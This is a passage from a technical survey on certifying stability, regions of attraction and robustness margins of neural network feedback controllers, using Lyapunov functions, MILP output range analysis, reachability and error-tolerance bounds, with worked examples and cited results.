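The true margin can't be above 1. The output is the first neuron's output w₁, and the first disturbance adds directly to that neuron's input. A block of size 1 can return w₁ unchanged, so the input becomes v₁ = s + w₁, where s is the signal from the rest of the loop. When s is positive, this equation has no solution, because w₁ equals v₁ for positive inputs. The best certificate therefore reaches at least 88 percent of the true margin, while the weakest certifies less than a tenth of the provable margin.

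All of these computations took less than 1.4 seconds, but the network is tiny. The filter stores two signals per neuron for every past step, so three steps of memory for 64 neurons would add 384 states to the proof.

### Lyapunov functions with other shapes

Better constraints don't help where the quadratic shape itself is the limit. In the loop with the load, let y be the distance from the equilibrium. The function

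V = y² + 0.056y³

rises more steeply on the right than on the left, and its level set around the equilibrium matches the lopsided region of attraction almost exactly. The quadratic function lost a tenth of that region.

Sum-of-squares programming, which Newton and Papachristodoulou used for the Duffing oscillator, searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions by solving a semidefinite program. It still represents the network by inequalities.

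The amount of computation rises quickly with the degree. If the proof treats each neuron output as a variable, a general expression of degree four in two states and 64 neuron outputs leads to a matrix with 2,278 rows, compared with 66 for a quadratic one. Using a variable for every neuron is practical for the four neurons in the Duffing example, but hardly for a typical trained controller.

### Testing V against the network itself

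Another option is to keep a simple V and compute its change with the actual network instead of the inequalities. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) compares this with two other methods on one loop. The plant is unstable, its two states stay nonnegative in closed loop, and the network imitates a conventional controller. The last column gives the largest certified starting value of the second state when the first starts at zero.

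| Method | Time | Certified second state |
|---|---|---|
| LMI of Yin and colleagues | 1.03 s | 3.9 |
| One sector bound for the whole network | 0.0005 s | 5.1 |
| Quadratic V, tested with the actual network | 5.45 s | 9.0 |

The true margin can also be bracketed by hand here. The network's output leaves the stable sector when the measured output, the sum of the two states, reaches 12.2. The loop has a second equilibrium at that point, near the state (3.8, 8.4), and never returns to zero if it starts there. On the straight line from zero to this equilibrium, the region from the single sector bound covers 42 percent of the distance, and the ellipse in the last row covers 92 percent.

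The 92 percent is not fully proven, however. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues check only sampled points on the boundary of the ellipse. A proof requires a program that rules out a violation at every point in between. Part of the ellipse also lies beyond the range where their sector bound holds, and the fast sector bound works only for positive systems.

### Searching the whole region for a violation

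Neural network verifiers compute bounds over entire boxes of states. In the one-neuron loop, a positive state moves towards zero if 0.2x − 0.7 tanh(x) is negative. For the box from 1 to 3, interval arithmetic takes the largest value of the first term, 0.6, and subtracts the smallest value of the second, 0.53. The resulting upper bound, 0.07, is positive, so the test is inconclusive. Splitting the box at 2 gives upper bounds of −0.13 for the lower half and −0.07 for the upper half, so both pass.

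Branch and bound splits inconclusive boxes until every piece passes. It also tightens the bounds on the two-neuron controller, because on a narrow box the bounds allow almost no inconsistency between the two neurons' values. With enough splits, the verified region can approach the true region on which a given V decreases.

Interval arithmetic never finishes near the equilibrium, because in any box that touches zero, the smallest value of tanh is zero and the growth term is positive. Linear bound propagation works there because it tracks how each neuron depends on the state. Between 0 and 3.4, tanh(x) lies above the line 0.293x, so the change in the state is at most −0.005x, and one box is enough. A local sector bound uses the same line, but a verifier can draw a new line for each box, while the LMI has to use one sector for the whole region.

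In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) use a verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, with Lyapunov functions that can themselves be neural networks. Their Lyapunov function V is the absolute difference between the network's output at the current state and at the equilibrium, plus a weighted distance between the two states. This makes V zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases.

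Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box and then took the largest level set that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues relax this. Every state in the box must satisfy at least one of two conditions:

1. V falls by at least a fixed fraction in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.
2. V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the region to be certified.

The certified region consists of all states in the box with V below ρ. Bisection finds the largest ρ that works. The region can touch the sides of the box and need not be a complete level set. In a two-state example with plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k), controller u = −x and V = x'x, the old rule certifies the circle inscribed in a square of side 2. The new rule certifies the whole square, which is 27 percent larger in area.

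Rounding and loose bounds still make verification difficult near the equilibrium, because the decrease in V tends to zero there. Yang and colleagues adjust the splitting so that it tends to cut the box at the equilibrium. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) instead verifies a shell between two level sets, c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. A loop that passes this test provably enters the inner level set, but proving convergence from there requires a separate argument, such as linearisation.

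### Adding a disturbance to the decrease condition

The conditions of Yang and colleagues assume an exact plant model, so what they certify is a margin in the starting state. To obtain a margin against model errors, V has to decrease for every allowed error. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, consider a plant in continuous time with an added disturbance d:

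dx/dt = f(x, u) + Gd, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε(x)

The matrix G determines where the disturbance enters, and its largest size ε may depend on the state. The worst disturbance pushes the state in the direction in which V rises fastest, so the condition becomes

∇V · f(x, u) + ‖∇V · G‖ ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

where ∇V is the gradient of V and ω is a chosen positive function. The second term is the price of robustness. It is larger where V is steep, so a V that serves well without disturbances can fail this test.

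A disturbance that never dies out keeps the state from settling at the equilibrium. Wei and colleagues therefore require V to decrease only outside a small ball, and prove that the state ends up near the equilibrium and stays there. In the one-neuron loop, with a disturbance of up to 0.05 per step, V still decreases for |x| between 0.10 and 3.24, so any state that starts with |x| below 3.24 ends up within about 0.1 of zero. These two limits move closer together as the disturbance grows, and meet at |x| = 1.24 when it reaches 0.344. A larger constant disturbance drives the state away from the equilibrium wherever it starts, so 0.344 is this loop's true margin against additive disturbances.

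The same condition covers model errors. If the error is at most a constant multiple of ‖x‖, ε(x) can be set to that multiple. Wei and colleagues point out that the guarantee is only as strong as the bound on the error, and finding a trustworthy bound is a separate problem.

### Region sizes and verification times

Wei and colleagues report how much of a chosen range of states each method certifies. For a pendulum with friction and a varying external torque, the range covers every angle and every angular velocity up to 3 radians per second.

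| System | Linear quadratic regulator | Earlier neural Lyapunov method | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 23% | 29% | 72–75% |
| Unicycle following a circular path | 51% | 44% | 62–64% |

These differences reflect the quality of the controllers as well as the conservatism of the methods, because each method comes with its own controller, and a better controller has a larger region of attraction to certify. The motor here can also hold the pendulum at any angle, unlike the motor in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, because it can deliver 15 newton-metres against a maximum gravity torque of 9.81.

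Wei and colleagues speed up the search by using networks with a built-in limit on their steepness, from which they derive bounds on the second and third derivatives. The simplest bound for a box takes the value at its centre and subtracts the most the function could fall before the edge. Halving the box's width halves the error of this bound and reduces the error of a bound that also uses the slope at the centre to a quarter. In the worst case, halving the tolerance for a system with eight states multiplies the number of boxes by 256 with the simple bound and by 16 with the one that uses the slope.

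The table shows how long it took to verify the decrease condition for a two-layer V. The third tool, dReal, is a general-purpose solver that searches for counterexamples.

| System | States | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 4.4 s | about 989 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | 1.9 s | failed | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | failed | about 107 s |
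| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 s | failed | over 4 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 506 s | failed | over 6 hours |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | failed | over 12 hours |

The two approximate dReal times leave out trials that hit the one-hour limit, two of four for the pendulum and three of four for the third-order system. α,β-CROWN failed because of numerical or internal errors, so we can tell little from its failures about how long a working version would take. It took 11 seconds to check whether V is positive for the robot arm, which is a simpler task, and the new method took about as long.

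The algorithm also accepts a condition once its upper and lower bounds are within a tolerance of each other, even if the lower bound is still slightly negative. The required decrease ω must therefore exceed this tolerance, or V might not decrease everywhere.

### Certificates from measured data

All these methods need a plant model. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* estimates one from measurements. The engineer lists functions that may appear in the dynamics, such as x, x² or sin x, and the recorded states, commands and rates of change determine their coefficients. With exact data and enough varied samples, the coefficients are exact too, and the certificate applies to the real plant.

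Noisy data are compatible with many sets of coefficients, so the robust version requires a single V to decrease for every model that fits the data within the assumed noise. The condition contains a positive weight, similar to a multiplier in an LMI, that balances the nominal decrease against the uncertainty. Training adjusts this weight together with the networks. More noise makes the condition harder to satisfy because more models fit the data. The guarantee fails if the engineer's list leaves out a function that matters.

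Solvers for this task can only work on a bounded set of states. The same paper notes that verification over all states is undecidable once sines or tanh neurons are involved, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. An LMI with global constraints can still certify stability from every starting state when a solution exists.

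## What does output range analysis prove about the loop?

A controller's output range is the range of commands it can send from a given set of states. Bounds on this range show whether any of those states could lead to a command beyond the actuator's limits. Proving that the loop stays inside a set or converges also requires the plant's equations and a separate argument about what happens after the last computed step.

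### Bounding the output of a network

Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, seek an interval that contains every output a network can produce from a polyhedron of inputs, which is a set with flat sides. Each end of the interval may overshoot the true extreme by at most a chosen tolerance δ.

The tool Sherlock finds the upper end of the output range by alternating between two searches. The local search climbs from a sample input towards a nearby maximum. This takes little compute because a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. The global search then looks for any input in the polyhedron whose output is at least δ higher. If it finds one, the local search restarts from that input. If no such input exists, the current value plus δ is a proven upper bound.

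The output range analysis tool Sherlock was applied to a controller with three inputs and two layers of 300 and 200 ReLU neurons. For states between −0.5 and 0.5 in each variable, the controller's commands lie between −2.69 and 3.00, so an actuator that can deliver ±3.1 would never saturate for these states. This result is not evidence that the controller stabilises the plant, because a network that always outputs zero would have an even narrower range.

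### One binary variable per neuron

The global search is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables may take only whole values. For a neuron with input v and output w = max(v, 0), Dutta and colleagues add a variable t that is either 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

w ≥ v

w ≤ v + Mt

w ≥ 0

w ≤ M(1 − t)

If t is 0, the first two inequalities give w = v, and the third then requires that v is not negative. If t is 1, the last two give w = 0, and the first then requires that v is not positive. The inequalities therefore describe a ReLU neuron exactly, whereas a sector bound also allows neurons that the network doesn't contain.

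The constant M must be at least as large as the magnitude of any neuron's input. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) uses the same encoding but requires only that M exceed the largest output of any neuron. This isn't quite enough, because if a neuron's input could reach −20 and M were 10, the program would leave out the states that cause this, and the computed bound could be too small.

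A large M is safe but slows the search. Solvers usually begin by letting t take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, and then split the problem into cases. With a fractional t, a neuron whose input is zero can output anything up to M/2, so a large M makes the first bounds almost useless. Dutta and colleagues suggest estimating M from the weights and the size of the input set.

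In the worst case, the number of cases the solver must check doubles with every neuron. The actual time also depends heavily on the weights. Sherlock took just under ten minutes on a trained network with two inputs and 1,500 neurons. But when Dutta and colleagues ran it on 100 random networks with ten inputs, 250 neurons and about half the weights nonzero, it finished none of them within the 20-minute limit.

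### Why the range alone is not enough

The simplest way to apply an output range to the loop is to assume that the plant can receive any command in the range at any state in the set. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, call this the input-output approach. They say it is overly conservative because it effectively treats the controller as an adversary.

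For the one-neuron loop with |x| up to 1, the commands lie between −0.533 and 0.533. The worst case combines the state x = 1 with the command +0.533, although the network outputs −0.533 there. This gives a bound of 1.2 + 0.533 = 1.73 on the next state, while the true maximum is 0.667. After three steps of this calculation, the bound is 3.98, which is outside the region of attraction, even though the true state has shrunk to 0.21 or less.

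For an unstable plant, the output range alone can't prove that the loop stays in any bounded region around the equilibrium, even if the analysis starts from a smaller set. If the set contains the equilibrium, the range of commands includes zero, so, as with the global sector, the proof would have to cover the plant without any control.

Splitting the set lets the analysis account for some of the command's dependence on the state. If we cut the interval from −1 to 1 at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and compute a separate range for each piece, the bound on the next state falls from 1.73 to 0.877. This is below 1, so the state provably stays in the set.

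Another remedy is to bound the command by linear functions of the state, as Jafarpour and colleagues do. On the same interval, the one-neuron controller's command stays within 0.057 of −0.533x. Substituting this into the plant's equation gives a bound of 0.724 without any splitting, close to the true value of 0.667.

### Adding the plant's equations

For a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), the MILP can represent the link between state and command exactly. Karg and Lucia include one copy of the network's inequalities for each time step and connect the copies through the plant's equations. The solver then maximises a linear function of the state after k steps, over all starting states in a given polytope (a bounded polyhedron). The maximum is the furthest that any trajectory starting in the polytope can be in the function's direction at step k.

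We show that every trajectory is inside a target polytope at step k by solving one such program for each side of the target. If no maximum lies beyond its side, the proof is complete. If one does, the solver returns a starting state whose trajectory is outside the target at step k, which is more informative than learning that an LMI has no solution.

Each bound is exact in its direction, but together the bounds may enclose a set larger than the true reachable set, which can have sides in other directions. Karg and Lucia choose the directions in advance. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) instead adapts them, also for ReLU controllers.

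With 50 neurons and ten steps, the program already has 500 binary variables. It takes less computation to analyze one step at a time, enclose the result in a simple shape, and start the next step from that shape. But every enclosure adds states that the loop can't reach, and the excess builds up from step to step, a problem called the wrapping effect.

Suppose a plant rotates the state by 1 radian per step. A square of starting states then turns without growing. But if we replace the set with an upright box around it after every step, the box gets 38 percent wider each time and is about seven times as wide as the original square after six steps. An upright box around the true set after six steps would be only 1.24 times as wide as the original square.

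### The relaxed version

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) avoids binary variables by using quadratic constraints. It describes each ReLU neuron by w ≥ v, w ≥ 0 and w² = vw, and adds constraints that compare the neurons with each other. The first three fix a neuron's output w exactly for a given input v. The bounds become loose because the method then adds up all the constraints with multipliers, as in the Lyapunov proofs, instead of going through the cases one by one. A semidefinite program finds a small polytope or ellipsoid guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach in one step, and the next step starts from that set.

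This method is not exact, so if the computed set overlaps a forbidden region, the real loop may or may not enter that region, and the method produces no trajectory to show which. The wrapping effect also applies, because it works one step at a time. But the method can handle larger problems than the exact approach, which Hu and colleagues note doesn't scale well with the size of the network or with the volume and dimension of the starting set.

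The first example in the Reach-SDP paper is a double integrator, a frictionless mass pushed by a force. The controller has two layers, with 10 and 5 neurons. Reach-SDP proved that every state in a starting box, with positions from 2.5 to 3 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, reaches a box of the same size around the origin in six steps. The second example is a quadrotor with six states and a controller of 64 neurons, analyzed over ten steps, or one second.

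Neither proof covers what happens after the last step, when a trajectory could leave the goal region again. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, point out that such guarantees do not readily extend to infinite time. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the semidefinite program with a linear one, which scales better, and splits the starting set to tighten the bound, but the bound still covers only a finite time.

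### From a few steps to all time

Karg and Lucia use the exact encoding to derive three guarantees for linear plants with ReLU controllers.

First, output range analysis can prove that the controller's commands stay within the actuator's limits. This requires only the network's output range. If the limits are fixed upper and lower bounds, the engineer can instead add two small ReLU layers that clip the output, which keeps the commands within the limits for every state without computing the range.

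The second guarantee is invariance. If every state in the starting polytope is inside it again after one step, the same holds for every later step, so the state never leaves. The polytope serves as the invariant set, as a level set does in a Lyapunov proof, but no function has to decrease. Invariance doesn't imply convergence, since the state could circle inside the polytope forever.

The third guarantee is asymptotic stability. Near the equilibrium no neuron switches, so the network is a single linear function Wx plus an offset. If the offset is zero and the eigenvalues of A + BW have magnitude below 1, this linear loop converges. The linear loop matches the real one only until a neuron switches, so the proof also needs a smaller set that the linear loop never leaves and in which no neuron switches. If the real loop takes every state in the starting polytope into that set after k steps,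 it converges from all of them.

The proof of convergence therefore depends entirely on the eigenvalues, as in Lyapunov's indirect method. Output range analysis proves only that the state reaches the region where this linear argument applies.

The theorem is useful only if every neuron is clearly on or clearly off at the equilibrium. A network without biases always has zero offset there, as Karg and Lucia remark, but all its neurons are exactly at their switching points, so the region in which none of them switches does not surround the equilibrium.

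A piecewise-linear version of the one-neuron loop makes the argument easy to check. We replace tanh(x) with a function that equals x between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside. This takes two ReLU neurons:

u = −0.7(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1)

In the linear region, where |x| is at most 1, the command is −0.7x and the state halves at every step. A state that starts at 2 moves to 1.70, 1.34 and 0.91, so every state with |x| up to 2 reaches the linear region within three steps. States with |x| up to 3 take up to nine steps, and states with |x| up to 3.49 take up to 31. The program needs more steps and binary variables as |x| approaches 3.5, where this loop's region of attraction ends. A Lyapunov proof avoids this growth because it covers all steps at once.

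### The ten-neuron case

Karg and Lucia tested the method on a plant whose two states are each limited to ±5 and whose commands are limited to ±1. The network has one hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons and imitates model predictive control. As trained, it did not bring the plant exactly to the equilibrium.

They removed the offset without retraining the network. The hidden layer alone determines where the neurons switch, so they changed only the output layer. They used a small convex optimisation to find the smallest change that removes the offset and makes the network match the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal linear feedback for a quadratic cost, near the equilibrium. The change was tiny, and the trajectories looked almost the same, except that they now ended at the equilibrium.

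The starting set is a ten-sided polytope. The one-step computation showed that the loop maps it into itself, so the state limits hold forever. After six steps, all trajectories were inside the small set around the equilibrium where the LQR applies, which proves asymptotic stability from the whole polytope.

Each six-step program has 72 binary variables, 12 per step, with one for each of the ten hidden neurons and one for each of the two neurons that the clipping layers add. Few of the 2^72 on-off patterns can occur. Each hidden neuron switches along a straight line in the plane of the two states, and ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces, so at most 56 of the 1,024 hidden-neuron patterns are possible at each step.

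The paper calls the plant a double integrator, but the matrix it prints is

| | position | velocity |
|---|---|---|
| next position | 0.5403 | −0.8415 |
| next velocity | 0.8415 | 0.5403 |

which is a rotation by 1 radian. The plant is therefore an undamped oscillator. The printed LQR gains, 0.2501 and 0.8290, are optimal for this matrix and the stated cost, so the computation most likely used the oscillator and only the name is wrong.

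Without control, a double integrator with any nonzero initial velocity drifts away, while the oscillator circles at a constant distance from the equilibrium. The controller only has to take energy out of the oscillator. This is easier than keeping a pendulum upright, so the case provides little evidence of how the method performs on unstable plants.

### Other plants and other neurons

The exact MILP encoding works only for piecewise-linear activation functions, so it excludes tanh. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) name this restriction and poor scaling to larger networks as drawbacks of MILP methods. Interval-based methods avoid both drawbacks, but their bounds are looser.

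Harapanahalli and colleagues prove invariance for nonlinear plants in continuous time. A continuous trajectory can't leave a box without crossing one of its faces, so they need to show only that the state doesn't move outwards at any face. They use linear bounds on the network, because cruder bounds can lose the network's stabilising effect, and they demonstrate the method on a system with eight states. In discrete time, checking the faces is not enough, since the state could jump out of the box from its middle in one step.

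Ye and colleagues work in discrete time on a related problem, in which the network is part of the plant model and the command is left open. They look for the largest set of states in which some command can always keep the state inside the set. Their algorithm divides the states into boxes, classifies each box as inside the set, outside it or undecided, and splits the undecided ones further. For a given plant model, no controller can keep the state within its limits from a starting point outside this set, so retraining a network controller won't help there.

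### Reading a margin from the slack

The invariance test also yields a margin. For each side of the starting polytope, the solver computes how close the state can be to that side after one step. This distance is the side's slack. A disturbance that pushes the state towards each side by no more than that side's slack can't take it out of the polytope, even if it acts at every step in the worst direction.

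For a system with several states, the tolerated disturbances form a polytope. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) defines the general form of this set, the Pontryagin difference, which contains the vectors that can be added to every point of one set without leaving another. Because the MILP bounds are exact, the polytope is exact too, and any constant disturbance outside it would push some state out of the starting set in one step. Karg and Lucia don't report the slack for their case, although it follows from the ten programs they solved to prove invariance.

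In the original one-neuron loop with tanh, a larger state always leads to a larger next state, so it is enough to check the ends of the interval. For |x| up to r, the slack is 0.7 tanh(r) − 0.2r.

| Starting states | Largest next state | Disturbance tolerated per step |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.223 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.24 | 0.896 | 0.344 |
| \|x\| ≤ 2 | 1.725 | 0.275 |
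| \|x\| ≤ 3 | 2.903 | 0.097 |
| \|x\| ≤ 3.49 | 3.489 | almost 0 |

The largest value, 0.344, is the loop's true margin against additive disturbances. It also applies to a state that starts at 0.5, because that state lies in the wider interval. The 0.223 in the first row means only that a disturbance of this size can't push the state beyond 0.5. A small slack can therefore result from a poor choice of set. An engineer who picks the largest invariant set will usually get a poor margin, because a set with slack on every side can usually be made larger.

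The slack can also cover model errors. For |x| up to 1, an error of 0.333 in the plant's growth factor changes the next state by at most 0.333, so the factor can rise from 1.2 to 1.53. The actuator's command is at most 0.533, so the actuator can lose up to 62 percent of it. Both limits agree with those from the Lyapunov proofs.

However, the slack guarantees only that the disturbed state stays in the set, not that it converges. Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest using an invariant set as a "robustness margin" in place of the equilibrium when disturbances persist, which suits a loop that never fully settles. Extending the convergence proof to model errors requires including the error at every step of the k-step program and having enough slack in the small set around the equilibrium as well.

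Output range analysis is especially weak at handling delays. If we know only that the state stays in the set |x| ≤ 1, a delayed command could differ from the current one by as much as 1.07, over three times the slack. The actual loop tolerates a one-step delay near the equilibrium, but proving this with an invariant set requires storing the previous command as an extra state and finding an invariant set for the enlarged system.

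## How much error in the network itself can the loop absorb?

Errors can also come from the controller. A network trained to copy another controller never copies it perfectly. Engineers may round its weights or delete neurons to fit it on a cheap chip, and its sensor readings are noisy.

The one-neuron controller multiplies the neuron's input by a weight of 1 and its output by a weight of 0.7. If the output weight falls to 0.263, the outer equilibria move in to ±1 and the certificate for |x| up to 1 is lost. For |x| up to 3, the weight can fall only to 0.603. These reductions of 62 and 14 percent are the same as for a weak actuator, because both scale the command. The input weight can fall to 0.294 for |x| up to 1 and to 0.427 for |x| up to 3. Widening the region reduces the tolerance much less for the input weight than for the output weight, because the neuron is nearly saturated at x =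 3 and its output there hardly depends on the input weight.

### A tolerance from the decrease of V

For larger networks, we can compare the network with a reference controller that already has a Lyapunov function. Suppose the reference lowers V by at least d(x) in one step from the state x. The network's command differs from the reference command by e(x), which moves the next state by Be(x), where B is the plant's input matrix. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, this adds at most L‖B‖‖e(x)‖ to V. So V still decreases as long as

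‖e(x)‖ < d(x) / (L‖B‖)

We use the piecewise-linear version of the one-neuron controller as the reference and treat the tanh neuron as an imperfect copy of it. The reference command is −0.7x for |x| up to 1 and stays at ±0.7 beyond that. With V = |x|, L and B are both 1. The reference lowers |x| by 0.5|x| inside the linear region and by 0.7 − 0.2|x| outside it. The copy's error is largest at |x| = 1, where it is 0.167. The decrease is larger than this error for |x| between 0.334 and 2.66, so every state that starts with |x| below 2.66 ends up within about 0.34 of zero.

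The tanh loop returns to zero from every state below 3.49. The comparison covers only part of this range because it uses the worst error at every state, even though the copy has almost no error at |x| = 3.

### Closing the gap around the equilibrium

The decrease d(x) goes to zero at the equilibrium, so a constant error bound always leaves a small neighbourhood uncertified. A better proof can't remove this neighbourhood without more information about the error, because a constant error of 0.167 satisfies the bound and would move the reference loop's equilibrium to exactly 0.334.

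One remedy is to show that the error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium. This holds if the error is zero at the equilibrium and its slope is bounded nearby. For |x| up to 0.34, the tanh copy's error is at most 0.08|x|. The reference halves the state at every step in this range, so with the copy at most 58 percent of the state remains after each step, and the state converges to zero.

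The other remedy is to make the error exactly zero near the equilibrium. Karg and Lucia did this by adjusting their network's output layer. An engineer can also switch from the network to a linear controller near the equilibrium, which takes a few more lines of code on the machine.

### Predictive controllers designed to be copied

Model predictive control is too slow for some machines, so many networks are trained to copy it. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues first design a predictive controller that stays stable if its commands are off by up to a chosen tolerance η, then train a network to copy it to within η. The predictive controller tolerates these errors because it plans with limits that are tighter than the real ones. The limits tighten further for later steps in the plan, since the effects of errors can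 build up.

The example is a chemical reactor with two states, temperature and concentration, which has to stay at an unstable operating point. The coolant flow can vary between 0 and 2, and η is 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of that range. The network has hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 tanh neurons and was trained on 1.6 million samples.

The error check compared the two controllers at every step of 34,980 simulated runs from random starting states. In 99.87 percent of the runs, the network stayed within the tolerance until the state reached a small region where a linear controller can take over. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed fraction is likely to lie from the true one, gives 99 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of starting states are safe. This isn't a proof for every state, and about 45 runs did exceed the tolerance, though that alone doesn't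 mean they were unstable.

The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a desktop computer. Afterwards, the network computed each command in 3 milliseconds. The predictive controller took 0.71 seconds, far longer than the 0.1 seconds between commands. The tolerable error also depends heavily on how the predictive controller is designed. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an earlier robust design would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on this reactor, which no training could achieve.

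### Computing the worst error exactly

Sampling can miss the state where the network's command differs most from the predictive controller's. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, compute the exact maximum difference over all allowed states for linear plants and ReLU networks by solving a MILP. The MILP encodes the network as in output range analysis, and it also encodes the predictive controller. In an optimal plan, each limit on a state or command either is reached or has no influence on the plan, and one binary variable per limit records which. The solution also gives the state where the largest difference occurs, which Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding to the training data.

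They use the predictive controller's optimal cost as V. Under the reference, V shrinks to at most a fraction γ of its value at each step. The tolerated error is

ζ = (ρ − γ)c / (sL)

where c is the value of V at the edge of the certified region, L is the steepness of V and s accounts for the plant's input matrix. The number ρ, between γ and 1, is the fraction to which V still has to shrink under the network. A larger ρ tolerates more error but guarantees slower convergence. In their experiments ρ is 0.9999, so the guarantee outside the small neighbourhood is a decrease of only 0.01 percent per step.

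Inside the neighbourhood, a second MILP computes the steepest slope of the error, and the proof requires this slope to stay below

ϑ = −λ ln(λ) / (s′ς)

Here the linear loop near the equilibrium shrinks any state to at most ςλᵏ times its original size after k steps, and s′ plays the same role as s. For the one-neuron loop, λ is 0.5 and the other constants are 1, so the formula allows a slope of 0.35. The linearised loop tolerates any slope below 0.5. The formula's limit is lower because it replaces a product with an exponential bound.

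The test plants are rows of two to four masses, connected to each other and to walls by springs and dampers. Each plant has four to eight states and up to three commands, with each command limited to ±1. The computation times are for a laptop.

| Case | Neurons | Worst error | Tolerated error | Time | Steepest slope of error | Tolerated slope | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 s | 0.17 | 0.19 | 8 s |
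| b | 42 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 s | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.8 s |
| c | 73 | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1179 s | 1.49 | 0.14 | 278 s |
| d | 62 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 s | 0.04 | 0.12 | 43 s |
| e | 62 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1083 s | 0.001 | 0.12 | 36 s |
| f | 63 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2126 s | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1371 s |

All six networks pass the error test, most easily. Cases c and f fail the slope test, so the proof shows only that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium in those cases. In simulation, both still performed almost exactly like the predictive controller.

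The error test is quite easy to pass on these plants. The reference commands are limited to ±1, so a network that always outputs zero is never off by more than 1 and would pass in cases a and b. This is consistent with the theorem, because damped masses tied to walls settle without any control. The MILP gives the worst error exactly, but Fabiani and Goulart estimated c and the steepness of V numerically, so they haven't fully proven the tolerances.

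The computing time depends more on the number of commands than on the number of states. Adding a second command to the same two masses raised the time from 13 to 225 seconds. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) extends both programs to reference controllers for uncertain plants, whose matrices can lie anywhere in a known polytope.

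### A power converter

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) combine a tolerance chosen in advance with the network's exact worst-case error. Their plant is a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. It has two states, current and voltage, and its command is the fraction of time that a switch is on. They designed a predictive controller that tolerates command errors of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 ReLU neurons to copy it.

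The MILP gave a worst-case error of 0.073, about a quarter below the tolerance. The loop therefore stays within its limits and reaches a small set around the operating point from every state where the predictive controller has a solution. Completing the proof of convergence requires switching to a linear controller inside that set.

### Checking the decrease without a tolerance

Setting the worst error against the smallest tolerance is pessimistic, because the two may occur at different states. Schwan and colleagues therefore also check the decrease of V directly. They minimise

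V(x) − V(x⁺) − ε‖x‖²

over all states x in the region, where x⁺ is the next state under the network and ε is a small positive number. If the minimum is not negative, V decreases everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium. V is the predictive controller's optimal cost, as before, so the program has to contain the optimal plans from both x and x⁺.

Schwan and colleagues compared the direct check with Fabiani and Goulart's conditions, using a double integrator with commands limited to ±1. Those conditions tolerate an error of 0.167 if the state only has to reach some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. For full convergence, the neighbourhood has to fit inside the region where the predictive controller is linear, and the tolerated error falls to 0.001. None of the trained networks was that accurate, and the slopes of their errors were generally orders of magnitude above the limit of 0.044.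 The direct check certified most of the same networks, including very small ones. It failed for some networks with one layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which Schwan and colleagues attributed to chance in the training.

The direct check also certified another power converter controller, a small network with an optimisation problem as one of its layers. Its worst error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the command's full range. So a large error can be harmless if it occurs where V has plenty of room to decrease.

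The objective is quadratic and nonconvex, which usually makes the program considerably harder to solve than a MILP. The network's output must also match the equilibrium command exactly, and the proof of convergence covers only level sets of V that fit inside the region. For the converter, Schwan and colleagues could guarantee only a very small region this way, compared with the set of states where the predictive controller works.

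### Rounded weights and deleted neurons

Rounding, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. If neighbouring storable values are h apart, each weight changes by at most h/2. For |x| up to 3, the guarantee allows the one-neuron controller's output weight to fall by up to 0.097, so any h below 0.19 is safe. With four bits for the range from −1 to 1, h is 0.133, which is small enough. With three bits, h is 0.286, which is too large for the guarantee to hold, although the weight would actually round to 0.714, which still works.

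To cover a whole range of roundings in the LMI, we can treat the weight changes as an unknown block, like an actuator error. If D is the change in one layer's weight matrix and z is the layer's input, the block returns q = Dz and satisfies

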